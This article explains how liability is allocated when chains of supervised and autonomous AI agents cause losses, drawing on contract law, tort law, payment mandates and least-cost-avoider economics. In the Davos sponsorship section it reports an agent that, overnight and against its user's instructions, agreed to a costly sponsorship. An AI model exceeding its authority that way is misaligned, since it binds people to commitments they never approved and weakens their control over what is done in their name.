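# Assigning responsibility across chains of AI agents with different autonomy levels

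## What is a chain of agents with different autonomy levels?

An AI agent is software, built around one or more AI models, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as searching websites, filling in forms, running code, sending messages and placing orders. A chain of agents is a sequence in which each agent passes a task, a message or a result to the next. The agents in a chain often come from different companies, which give them different amounts of freedom. One may need an employee's approval before spending any money, while the next buys and sells overnight without supervision. If the chain causes a loss, a person or a company has to bear it, because present law does not treat software as a legal person. Lawyers and economists have only begun to work out who that should be.

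Researchers have never agreed on what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement back to the 1970s and shows that it persists in how leading companies describe agents. OpenAI writes of "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own work and use of tools. A broader definition is more useful for questions of liability. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it act, including by messaging other agents. The ability to act matters legally because, as *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out, a chatbot often does harm only when a person acts on its output, whereas an agent can do harm directly.

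### The five autonomy levels

An agent's autonomy level measures how much a person takes part while the agent works. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sets out the best-known scale, which names each level after the role left to the user, meaning whoever gives the agent its task.

| Level | User's role | Who does what | Control the agent must offer | Examples, June 2025 |
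|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request | The user starts or approves every action | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent plan and work side by side | Either can hand control to the other | OpenAI Operator |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks for advice | Ways to give detailed feedback | Gemini Deep Research, Replit Agent |
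| 4 | Approver | The agent comes back only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off | Approval of consequential actions | Devin, Manus |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read the logs | An emergency off switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the scale with a request for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out. The request, model and tools are the same at every level. At level 1, the user plans and reads, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page. At level 2, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The user does the data analysis, leaves the reading to the agent, and can take back any part at any time. At level 3, the agent runs the project and asks the user for advice, for instance on which strand of the literature to examine more closely. The user can ask for changes but can no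 longer take over. At level 4, the agent picks its own sources and datasets, and stops only when it needs something like a password or approval of the report's format. At level 5, the user sends the request and gets a finished report.

In commerce, the distinction between levels 4 and 5 matters most. A *supervised agent* needs a person's approval for consequential actions, while a *fully autonomous agent* plans and acts without asking anyone, even if someone can shut it off. Feng and colleagues observe that a level 4 agent that needs only one simple approval to finish a job poses risks similar to those of a level 5 agent, and an approver who clicks without reading adds little oversight.

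The word "user" can also mislead, because Feng and colleagues allow another agent to fill that role. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot passes it to a specialist medical agent, becoming that agent's user. An agent could therefore be at level 4 with no human involved, because its approver is also software. Only people and companies can be liable, so the relevant measure for liability is how much a *person* takes part.

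### Autonomy is a setting

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy level is a design choice, separate from its capability (how well it performs its tasks) and from what they call agency, which depends largely on the tools it can use. An agent with only a calculator can run unattended all day, while an agent with a browser and many other tools may consult its user at every turn. A developer can therefore build the same model into an agent at any of the five levels.

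Usage data from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, supports this fairly well. By default, users must approve each action, but they can switch on automatic approval for everything. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the figure passed 40% by the 750th session. The agent's longest uninterrupted stretches of work also grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 within a few months. This growth showed no jumps when new models came out, though one would expect jumps if capability alone set the level of autonomy. The data covers one company's product, and most of its users write software, so the exact percentages may not apply to purchasing.

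In the same data, experienced users interrupted the agent more often than beginners did, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. The five levels do not neatly capture a user who approves nothing in advance but interrupts when something looks wrong. Such a user has more power than an observer but is not quite an approver.

Products on sale rarely stay at one level either. Staufer and colleagues applied the scale to 30 widely used agents, using public documentation and the developers' replies. They rated ChatGPT Agent at levels 2 to 4, with user approval required for sensitive steps such as a checkout. They rated Perplexity's Comet browser at levels 4 to 5, with no such approval step. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, runs at levels 1 to 3 during configuration and can run at level 5 afterwards, when a database change triggers it. For four of the 30 products, Staufer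 and colleagues found no documented way to stop the agent, although all four can run on their own.

An agent's autonomy level may not be fully independent of its capability. A developer can always turn autonomy down, but an agent that runs unattended beyond its competence will fail with no one supervising it. Feng and colleagues wanted to keep autonomy and capability separate, but the test they propose for assigning levels measures what the agent can manage alone, which is close to capability. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then adds user involvement round by round until the agent clears a pass mark. The least involvement that suffices determines the level. For liability, it is enough that somebody chose the setting within the range of what the agent can do, whether that was the developer who shipped the default, the company that configured the agent, or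 the user who turned the approvals off. A court can ask whether that choice was a careful one.

### Working for the same side, and dealing with the other side

The word "chain" can cover two different ways that agents interact. One is delegation, in which a user gives a task to an orchestrating agent, which splits it up and assigns the parts to other agents. Every hand-off (the point at which one agent passes a task or information to another) serves the same person's goal. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes this pattern in Claude Code, where the main agent gives some of its work to "subagents" that run in parallel. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) compares the orchestrating agent to a local manager. The user may deal only with the orchestrating agent and never see its exchanges with the agents below it.

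The other is an interaction between opposed parties, where each agent represents someone who can gain at the other's expense. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) lists such agents, some already on the market, that negotiate bills and pursue complaints over the phone for customers, call restaurants to book a table, make sales calls, or negotiate with a vendor for a company's purchasing department. It argues that developers mostly train and test agents as if there were only a user and a task, and leave out the person the agent is supposed to protect from its conversational partner. Researchers have begun to simulate whole markets of this kind. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), "assistant agents" shop for customers while "service agents" keep the catalogues, manage the prices and process the orders for businesses. An interaction is a *mixed encounter* when its two sides have different degrees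 of human involvement.

In the most concrete trial so far, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold real goods without any person seeing the terms first. Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees, gave each one's agent $100 to spend, and had its model Claude briefly interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then haggled on an office message board. Nobody could intervene once trading had begun, and the agents did not seek their owners' approval for deals. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met afterwards to swap the goods. One man's agent had bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some participants a weaker model. The same broken bicycle sold for $65 when the stronger model was selling it and $38 when the weaker one was, and people with the weaker model generally did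 not notice that they were doing worse. The participants were colleagues trading odds and ends, and Anthropic says real deployments should not look like this.

The distinction affects who owes what to whom. A company that supplies an agent for part of a delegated task has agreed to help the person who set the task, while a seller has made no such commitment to a buyer. The seller may bargain in its own interest but may not misdescribe the goods.

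### The people behind each agent

Every agent involves at least three roles. The *developer* builds the model or the agent, which often come from different companies. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all of the 30 products rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, regardless of who built the rest of the product. The *deployer* is the organisation that puts the agent into operation. The *user* gives it its task. One firm can hold several of these roles, as when a retailer builds and runs its own sales agent.

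No single role gives a full view of the agent. Staufer and colleagues describe the agents that businesses build on platforms like HubSpot's as a joint product of the platform provider and the business. The provider cannot foresee every setting in which its customers will use the agent, and the customer cannot inspect the underlying model. The think tank interface calls this a problem of "many hands", in which so many parties contributed that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the outcome.

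Gabison and Xian expect that attempts to shift blame to an AI system by presenting it as a separate legal entity will keep failing. They write that "the ultimate principal is always a human", where a principal is someone on whose behalf another acts. So a company cannot escape a claim merely by pointing out that its agent acted autonomously. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which announced guidance for companies that deploy agents, Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) also stresses that humans remain ultimately accountable.

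### An order for 1,000 packs

In an invented example that combines these elements, a firm needs 1,000 units of a component. Its purchasing assistant, a supervised agent at level 4, finds sellers and drafts orders but cannot place an order until an employee approves it. The assistant deals with a seller's sales agent, which is fully autonomous, at level 5. The sales agent does not hold the product data, so it has asked a catalogue agent run by a third company for the pack size.

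The component comes in packs of ten, but the catalogue agent wrongly describes a pack as one unit. The sales agent passes this description on, and the purchasing assistant relies on it to draft an order for 1,000 packs. An employee of the buyer approves the order within seconds, and the sales agent accepts it without checking the quantity. The firm buys 10,000 units and loses $100,000.

Both kinds of meeting occur here. The seller's side delegated when it asked an outside agent for the pack size. The sale itself was a mixed encounter between opposed parties, with a person involved only briefly, and on only one side.

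PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that agents already negotiate supplier contracts and close deals, and that companies are still working out how much authority to give them. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), automation appeals to firms because it lets them bargain with suppliers that are too small to be worth a human negotiator's time. It also warns that systematic errors then multiply across transactions along with the gains. For example, a wrong pack size in a catalogue could cause errors in every order that relies on it.

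### Three senses of "responsible"

Asking who was responsible for the $100,000 loss can mean asking who or what caused it, who deserves blame, or who must pay. *Causal responsibility* means having contributed to the outcome, which software can do as easily as a person. The catalogue agent's wrong answer and the hasty approval both helped to cause the loss, as did the acceptance without a quantity check, if a check would have caught the error. *Moral responsibility* means deserving blame, which normally requires having been able to understand the situation and act otherwise. The employee may deserve some blame, or perhaps the manager who gave the employee hundreds of orders a day to approve. *Legal responsibility*, or liability, falls on whoever a court will order to pay.

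Software can help cause a harm without its developer being held responsible, as the 2023 American case *Mata v. Avianca* shows. Two lawyers filed court papers that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The judge punished the lawyers and their firm, and OpenAI bore no responsibility, because, as Gabison and Xian explain, the lawyers owed the court accurate information. Statutes written for agents that trade on people's behalf are also scarce, but the case shows that judges have older rules to apply in the meantime. This qualifies the remark in Anthropic's account of *Project Deal* that legal frameworks for such agents "simply don't exist yet".

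Most of those rules belong to tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which in the United States varies from state to state. Gabison and Xian set out the main ones:

- Under *negligence*, the victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of reasonable care, and thereby caused the harm. A defendant who was careful enough pays nothing, even if its conduct caused the loss.
- Under *strict liability*, the victim need only show that the defendant's conduct caused the harm, and the court does not ask how careful the defendant was. Courts keep this rule for special cases such as abnormally dangerous activities.
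- *Product liability* makes a manufacturer answer for harm from a defective product, whether the fault lies in the making of one item, in the design, or in the warnings. It is often strict, though for a design defect the victim usually has to show that a safer and affordable alternative design existed.
- *Vicarious liability* makes a principal pay for wrongs that its agent commits within the scope of the job, as a taxi company pays when its driver hits a pedestrian.

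The law has not settled which liability rule governs an AI agent. Strict liability is more likely to apply if a court sees the agent as a product, and negligence if it sees a service. Gabison and Xian describe the classification of software as a question of fact, to be argued case by case. The purchasing example is harder because it involves no injury or property damage, and courts are generally slower to award tort damages for purely financial loss. The buyer and the seller also have a contract, or at least appear to have one.

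The firm has 9,000 components it does not need and is $100,000 poorer. Its own employee approved the order. The seller chose to let an agent accept orders of any size without human review, the catalogue company supplied the false figure, and the developers built agents that let it through. Who should bear the loss, and in what shares if it is divided?

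## When a supervised agent deals with an autonomous one, whose mistake binds whom?

Contract law applies to the $100,000 loss before tort law does. If the order for 1,000 packs is a valid contract, the buyer owes the price and must try to recover it from someone else. If the buyer can set the order aside, the components go back and the seller bears the loss. So it matters whether two pieces of software, one supervised by a hurried employee and the other by nobody, can make a contract at all.

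### How software makes a contract

In the United States, the main text on contracts made by software agents is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that every state except New York has enacted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action, or respond to a message, "without review or action by an individual". Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what they were doing or looked at the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person, whether that person is acting for themselves or for an employer.

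A contract normally needs two parties who mean to agree, and software has no intentions in the legal sense. In the official comments to the Act, the drafters said the intention comes from the people who program and use the machine. They treated an electronic agent as a tool, and whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results. Section 9 therefore attributes an order to the company whose computer issued it, just as if an employee had typed it. The drafters had in mind systems such as a carmaker's computer that orders parts within preset limits. They also foresaw software able to "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and left the courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if such software arrived.

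The UN's trade-law commission (UNCITRAL, 2025) addressed the same questions with AI in mind in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024 and published with a guide for legislators. The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it. Under Article 5, a contract does not fail merely because no human reviewed it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action according to whatever procedure the parties agreed, and otherwise to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The guide suggests identifying that person by asking who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. An unexpected result does not change the attribution. A seller that rents its sales agent from a software company is still the party to the sale, and the Model Law leaves any claim against the software company to other law.

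Air Canada tried to avoid this kind of attribution in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024. After a death in the family, a passenger asked the airline's chatbot about fares. It told him he could apply for a discount after booking, which the airline's policy did not allow. The airline argued that the chatbot was legally distinct from the company and had to answer for its own statements (Vonk, 2026, *When your agent promises something that is not true*). The tribunal found this argument remarkable and held that a customer need not check one part of a company's website against another. The airline had to pay damages for negligent misrepresentation, or carelessly giving false information that someone reasonably relies on.

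A small-claims ruling does not bind other courts, but legislators have taken a similar approach. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes California's AB 316, which bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a defence in itself.

### What section 10 does with an error

Attribution makes each side answerable for its own software, but it does not settle what happens when a message contains a mistake. Section 10 of the US Act covers changes and errors in transmissions between the parties. The outcome depends partly on whether a person was dealing with a machine. A court would take it in this order:

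1. Had the parties agreed on a "security procedure", meaning a way to detect changes or errors? If one side followed it and the other did not, and the side that skipped it would otherwise have caught the error, the side that followed it can cancel the effect of the faulty message.
2. If that rule does not apply, did an individual make a mistake while dealing with the other side's electronic agent? The individual can cancel if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the mistake. He or she must also report it promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and have had no benefit from them.
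3. In every other case, the parties' contract and the ordinary law of mistake apply.

When two machines deal with each other, step 2 does not apply. The official comments call an electronic agent's mistake a "system error". Step 1 covers it if the parties had agreed on a procedure that would have caught it, and step 3 covers it if they had not. Someone who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a seller's website may therefore be able to use step 2 to undo the order, while a company whose ordering software made the same mistake could not use that step.

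The drafters' reason was that two people can often catch a slip before anyone acts on it, whereas an automated seller may already have shipped the goods. The rule also encourages sellers to add a confirmation screen, because a customer who has had a chance to correct the order can no longer use step 2. Sellers cannot remove this protection in their standard terms.

Step 1 is the more interesting rule for chains of agents because it applies to both people and machines, regardless of where the error came from. Suppose a buyer and a seller agree that every order will carry a separate control total, and that the recipient will check the order against it before accepting. The buyer's system garbles an order for 100 items, changing it to 1,000, but the control total is still 100. If the seller's agent accepts without checking, the buyer can cancel, even though its own system made the error. The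 National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws reasoned that the party that skipped the check was in the best position to avoid the problem. This is close to the economists' idea of the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented a loss at the lowest cost.

The rule works only if the parties agreed on a procedure beforehand, and many firms whose agents meet for the first time will have no such agreement. Under the rule, the order is either binding or not, so a court cannot split the loss.

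### Unexpected actions under the UN model law

The UN model law starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of what its automated system does. Under Article 8, however, which countries may leave out, the other party cannot rely on an automated action if the party whose system acted could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or should have known, that it was not expected.

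Under UNCITRAL's guide, the first condition is objective, so a court would look at the type of transaction, trade practice and perhaps what the user had been told about the system. The drafters had in mind outcomes so far from what the party expected that it would have refused the contract or accepted it only on fundamentally different terms. A purchasing agent's offer of $40,000 for a $40 part would probably meet both conditions. An order for twice as many parts as the firm needs would probably fail the second, because a seller rarely knows how many its customer needs.

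Step 2 of section 10 helps a person who makes a mistake while dealing with a machine, whereas Article 8 helps a party whose own machine acts unexpectedly. The guide expressly leaves a person's input errors to another UN text. A supervised agent fits neither rule well. The buyer will struggle to present an order as the machine's unexpected act once an employee has approved it, or as the employee's own mistake when the machine drafted it.

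### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

Article 8 and the law of mistake both depend on what the other side knew, which is an odd test to apply to a program. *Algorithmic Contracts* explains that a unilateral mistake occurs when one party is wrong about a fundamental term of the contract and the other party is aware of it. The leading case comes from Singapore, whose courts had earlier applied this rule against online shoppers who ordered large numbers of laser printers at S$66 each, when the real price was S$3,854. The shoppers knew the price was a mistake, so they could not hold the seller to it.

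In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a Singapore Court of Appeal case, software made the disputed trades on both sides. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program. In April 2017 a fault on Quoine's side cut the exchange off from outside price data. B2C2's program then sold ether for about ten bitcoin apiece, roughly 250 times the market rate, to two customers whose positions the exchange's software was closing out automatically. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that a majority of four judges held Quoine liable.

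The majority reasoned that a program of this kind only does what its programmer set it to do, so the court should examine the programmer's knowledge. B2C2's programmer, Mr Boonen, had set the ten-bitcoin price as a fallback for when the program lacked market data. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the test was whether he knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken party would accept such an offer, and whether he acted to take advantage of that. The relevant period ran from the programming up to the moment of the contract, so a programmer who learned of a fault and left the program running could lose.

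Boonen passed the test. Asia Law Network explains that the majority also thought the real mistake was about how the platform worked, not about a term of the contract. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked whether a reasonable trader seeing those trades would have recognised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's test fits today's agents poorly. B2C2's program was deterministic, so the same inputs always produced the same output, and one man had chosen the price. Nobody chooses the individual prices that a language model agrees to. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* considers the harder case where the system is unpredictable and no human is in the loop. In the purchasing example, the developer of the sales agent has never heard of the component, and the seller's staff set only general limits.

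A test based on what particular people knew also favours the side that has no one supervising its agent. The buyer's employee saw the order and can be asked what he or she noticed. No one at the seller saw it, so no one there knew of a mistake. A firm could therefore improve its legal position by supervising its agent less. Lord Mance's test avoids this because it depends on what a reasonable person would have concluded from the order itself. The second condition of Article 8 is similar, since it covers what a party should have known.

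### The Davos sponsorship

The best-known real dispute reverses the purchasing example, in that an autonomous agent made the commitment and a human accepted it. The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report from March 2026, describes how Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a tiny San Francisco startup, asked an agent one evening in January to arrange a speaking slot for him at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent found people connected with the event, texted them and had a long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland. By morning it had secured a place, but it had also agreed, against his instructions, to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship.

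Heyneman could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend. The dispute seems never to have reached a court, so whether the deal bound him is still unsettled. Swiss law might well have governed the deal, but the American and UN rules show the difficulties.

He used the agent to negotiate, so its messages are attributed to him. Step 2 of section 10 does not help him either, since it protects the person dealing with the machine, here the Swiss businessman.

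If Heyneman had sent a human assistant, the law of agency would have applied. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains that an agent's actual authority covers the principal's instructions and whatever the agent reasonably thinks is necessary to carry them out. An agent told to spend up to $100 on a delivery who spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50. Heyneman had not authorised a sponsorship, so a human assistant would have lacked actual authority. The deal could still have bound him through *apparent authority*, which arises when the principal's own conduct leads the other side to reasonably believe that the agent may make the deal. He could then have claimed the money back from the assistant. An AI agent has no money, so the loss has to fall on the user, the counterpart or a company behind the agent.

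Article 8 would give Heyneman a better argument, though not an easy one. He could say that he did not expect the commitment because he had instructed the agent otherwise. But a court might reply that anyone who lets software negotiate overnight and send messages in his name should expect it to agree to something. He would also have to show that the businessman should have known that the commitment was unexpected. An offer to pay for a sponsorship does not look like a mistake when it comes from a founder who wants a stage at Davos. That would change if the businessman knew he was texting with software, or if the agent had mentioned its instructions.

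Yao uses tort law to reach a result more favourable to the user. Heyneman set a goal and the agent chose the means, as an independent contractor does, and a general request for speaking access should not authorise a five-figure payment. On this view, the developer or deployer may be liable if the software let the agent agree to payment terms without a spending cap or confirmation step. The user would share the fault if he had knowingly let the agent make contracts at its own discretion.

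This is a sensible way to deal with the user and the software company, but it helps the businessman less, since he may have done nothing wrong and would have to pursue a company he had never dealt with. On the contract rules alone, Heyneman was probably at real risk of owing the full sum, and his better claim was against whoever let the agent commit him without asking.

Andrew Lee, whose company Shortwave built the agent, recommends letting a bot draft any number of emails but send none without checking first, which would make it a supervised agent. He also told CBS News that such problems can arise when a user gives conflicting instructions, which puts some of the responsibility back on the user.

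### How payment systems allocate the loss

Few people will go to court over an agent that books the wrong hotel, so for everyday purchases the payment system's rules matter more, particularly those on *chargebacks*, in which the cardholder's bank reverses a payment and the merchant usually loses the money. Cardholders usually claim that they never authorised the payment, that the goods never arrived, or that the goods were not as described.

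An agent can fail its user without triggering any of these. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines an agent with $5,000 to arrange a family holiday. It books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer in which the airline's agent has quietly removed the checked bags. The user authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered.

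Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, is meant to record what the user authorised. It uses digitally signed statements called "mandates", and the original design has different ones for supervised and unsupervised purchases. A shopper who is present signs a *cart mandate* for the exact goods and price, while one who will be away signs an *intent mandate* in advance, with conditions such as a price ceiling and a deadline. The agent may buy once those conditions are met. A third document, the *payment mandate*, shows the bank and card network that an agent was involved and whether a person was present.

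A signed cart makes it hard for the shopper to deny having approved the purchase. An intent mandate leaves more room for dispute because the agent has to interpret it. *From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026) describes a further gap, which arises when an airline's agent gets approval for a hotel's offer, the hotel revises the terms, and the agent accepts them. The mandate is valid, but it does not by itself prove that the approval covered the revised terms. Similarly, according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), the protocol's records can show what information each participant received, but they do not resolve who pays when the agent buys something the user did not approve.

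The card networks have not filled this gap. Visa and Mastercard have both set up programmes for purchases by agents, as AARP reported when they were new, but these programmes handle payments and do not settle who is responsible for mistakes. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026, it required the user to approve every purchase. The wallet's terms leave delivery and returns to the merchants and preserve existing card-dispute protections. Wagman, writing that month, found no rule for deciding whether responsibility falls on the user who gave a vague instruction, the provider whose model misread it or the merchant whose agent extracted worse terms.

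For now, the user usually bears the loss unless the merchant agrees to a refund. US law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit-card use at $50, but the cap does not apply if whoever used the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. A user who gives an agent a card and tells it to shop will often struggle to argue that the purchase was unauthorised.

Wagman wants the industry to settle the matter in advance, on the model of the liability shift for chip cards. Before the shift took effect in American shops in October 2015, the bank that issued a card generally absorbed the loss when someone used a counterfeit copy in a shop. Afterwards, if a criminal copied a chip card's magnetic stripe and used the copy at a till with no chip reader, the loss moved to the merchant's side. If the bank had never issued a chip card, the loss stayed with the bank, and nobody had to prove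 carelessness in either case. The security-procedure rule in section 10 follows much the same logic, but the card network's rules already bind every bank and merchant that accepts its cards, so the two sides don't need a separate agreement with each other.

Under a chip-card model for agents, a merchant that fails to verify a mandate could bear the loss, as could an agent's provider that skips a required confirmation before a non-refundable purchase. The model suits checks that leave a clear record, such as a valid signature, a matching total or an approval before payment, because they are as easy to settle as whether a till has a chip reader. It offers little help when an agent passes every check but chooses badly, since people can argue at length about whether the agent properly understood "near the beach". Wagman also doubts that the companies writing the protocols will settle liability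 on their own, because each would prefer the loss to fall on someone else.

### The order for 1,000 packs

The purchasing order is almost certainly a contract. Section 14 covers deals between an electronic agent and a person acting for a firm, and the employee's approval turned the assistant's draft into the buyer's order. Whether the buyer can get out of it depends on details that would have seemed minor at the time.

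| Version of the facts | Step in section 10 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The employee types "1,000 packs" directly to the sales agent, meaning 1,000 units, and gets no chance to correct it | 2 | The buyer may be able to cancel |
| The firms had agreed to check unit totals against stock records; the buyer did its part and the sales agent skipped the check | 1 | The buyer can cancel if the check would have caught the error |
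| The firms had the same agreement; the seller did its part and the employee skipped the check | 1 | The buyer cannot cancel under this rule |
| The original example: a false pack size, a quick approval and no agreed procedure | 3 | The contract and the ordinary law of mistake decide |

Even in the first version, the seller could argue that step 2 of section 10 protects only people buying for themselves because, unlike section 14, it doesn't expressly cover an individual acting for someone else. The buyer must also not have benefited from the goods, so it would have to give up all 10,000 units, including the 1,000 it needs.

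In the original example, the buyer's best argument is that the seller's agent gave a false description. The agent said that a pack was one unit, and the law attributes that statement to the seller, as it attributed the chatbot's statement to Air Canada. The buyer can make this argument even though the figure came from a third company. American contract law also often lets a party escape a contract based on a serious mistake if the other side's fault caused the mistake, or if both sides relied on the same wrong assumption.

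In reply, the seller's best evidence would be the employee's approval, a step the buyer added to protect itself. If the surplus is worthless, a loss of $100,000 on 9,000 units implies a price of about $11 each, so the order would have come to roughly $111,000 instead of the $11,000 or so that 1,000 units should have cost. Someone whose job is to approve orders might have been expected to notice that. The passenger in *Moffatt* was entitled to trust what he read on an airline's website, but a court may expect more of a professional buyer.

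If the buyer wins, the seller takes back the components and can try to recover its costs from the catalogue company under whatever contract they have. If the buyer loses, it must pay in full and rely on tort law for any claim against the catalogue company, because the two have no contract. Either way, contract law initially puts the whole loss on one firm, although all three had a chance to prevent it.

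## Who in the chain could have prevented the loss most cheaply?

The firm that bears the $100,000 loss under contract law may have a claim against someone else. Many economists would make the least-cost avoider pay, meaning the party that could have prevented the loss most cheaply, because this gives that party a reason to take the precaution next time. In the purchasing chain, the least-cost avoider could be the buyer, the seller, the catalogue company or the developers.

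### Calabresi's argument

The idea goes back to *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. In *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, the legal economist Richard Posner (2005) recalls that economic thinking about accidents had previously dealt only with compensating victims. Calabresi argued that liability also changes how people act before an accident. He took it as axiomatic that the main job of accident law is to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them.

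On Calabresi's approach, the law should not push anyone to prevent accidents when prevention costs more than the accidents would. If the buyer had two employees telephone the seller about every order, it would almost never receive the wrong number of components, but the calls might cost more than the errors. Calabresi also counted the cost of running the legal system, so a rule that needs a week of expert evidence to find the cheapest avoider of a $500 loss would defeat its purpose.

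The cheapest avoider may not be the party most at fault. Fault depends on how far someone's conduct fell short of what others could expect, while the cost of prevention depends on practical matters such as who holds the right data. In the purchasing example, the catalogue company supplied the false figure, perhaps carelessly, and the seller merely believed a supplier. But suppose the same protection would cost the catalogue company $30 an order and the seller $2. The seller would then be the cheaper avoider, though most people would blame the catalogue company.

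Taken alone, this principle can lead to results that seem unjust. Someone who pays a fraudulent invoice could often have avoided the loss with one telephone call, but that is no reason to let the fraudster keep the money. According to Hackney's *Guido Calabresi and the Construction of Contemporary American Legal Theory* (2014), Calabresi treated justice as a constraint on the goal of reducing costs, though he wrote very little about what justice required.

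### The Hand formula

Calabresi called the fault system of negligence law "absurd". Posner replied that Calabresi had never studied how it worked in practice, and that judges may already have been weighing costs much as he wanted. The best-known sign of this is a formula Judge Learned Hand set out in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947).

In January 1944, in New York harbour, a tug's deckhand and a harbourmaster who worked for another company adjusted the mooring lines of a barge, the *Anna C*, and did it badly. The barge broke loose and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it, and it sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours. Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should have had someone aboard. He wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity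 of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

A precaution is part of due care if it costs less than the expected loss. Hand put no figures into the formula. He reasoned that the danger was considerable because tugs were constantly moving barges in a crowded wartime harbour, and that the owner should have kept an attendant aboard during daylight working hours. He also thought that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", so the attendant did not have to be there all the time.

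The absent attendant is like an employee who is supposed to watch an AI agent but does not. Hand reasoned that the men who adjusted the lines would have ignored the attendant's protests, so his absence did not contribute to the collision, and the owner could recover the collision damage in full. But the attendant would have found the leak, and two tugs with pumps could have kept the barge afloat, so the owner bore a third of the damage from the sinking. On this reasoning, a supervisor's absence affects liability only for losses that the supervisor would have prevented.

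American judges usually tell juries to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, rather than giving them the formula. The formula is still a natural starting point for an economist, but it needs adjusting because most precautions reduce a risk without removing it. The cost of a precaution should be compared with the *reduction* in expected loss that it brings.

### The purchasing order in figures

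Suppose one order in 1,000 contains a pack-size error, and each error costs $100,000. The expected loss is then $100 an order. Suppose also that a careful human review costs the buyer $40 in staff time and catches 60% of the errors, while an automatic check by the seller, which compares the catalogue's pack size with the seller's stock records, costs $2 and catches 80%.

| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected loss that remains | Total per order |
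|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Human review only | $40 | $40 | $80 |
| Automatic check only | $2 | $20 | $22 |
| Both | $42 | $8 | $50 |

The last row applies if the two precautions fail independently. The review misses 40% of the errors and the check misses 20% of those, so 8% of all errors go undetected.

The seller is the least-cost avoider by a wide margin. Over 1,000 orders, the check costs $2,000 and prevents $80,000 of expected loss, while the review costs $40,000 and prevents $60,000. Adding the review to the check would increase the total cost, because even a flawless review would cost $40 per order to prevent the remaining $20 of expected loss.

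The Hand formula can therefore mislead a court that applies it to one party at a time. On its own, the review costs $40 and saves $60, so a buyer that skipped it would look negligent. But the review is worth doing only if the seller has no check. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, point out that courts can handle this within ordinary negligence law by requiring no care from the more expensive avoider. The buyer could then skip the review without being negligent. This works only where one side's precaution makes the other's unnecessary. If a single error cost more than about $333,000, the review would be worth adding to the check, and both sides should take care.

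If the two firms could bargain easily, it would matter much less which one the law held responsible. Hackney describes the economist Ronald Coase's argument that private bargains can solve such problems when legal entitlements are clear and bargaining is not too costly. A buyer that had to bear the loss could pay the seller $10 an order to run the check, which would cut the buyer's expected cost from $80 to $30 and earn the seller $8. Regular trading partners may well agree on something like this, but two agents that meet over a single order probably will not. In that case, leaving the loss with the buyer costs $58 an order more than necessary.

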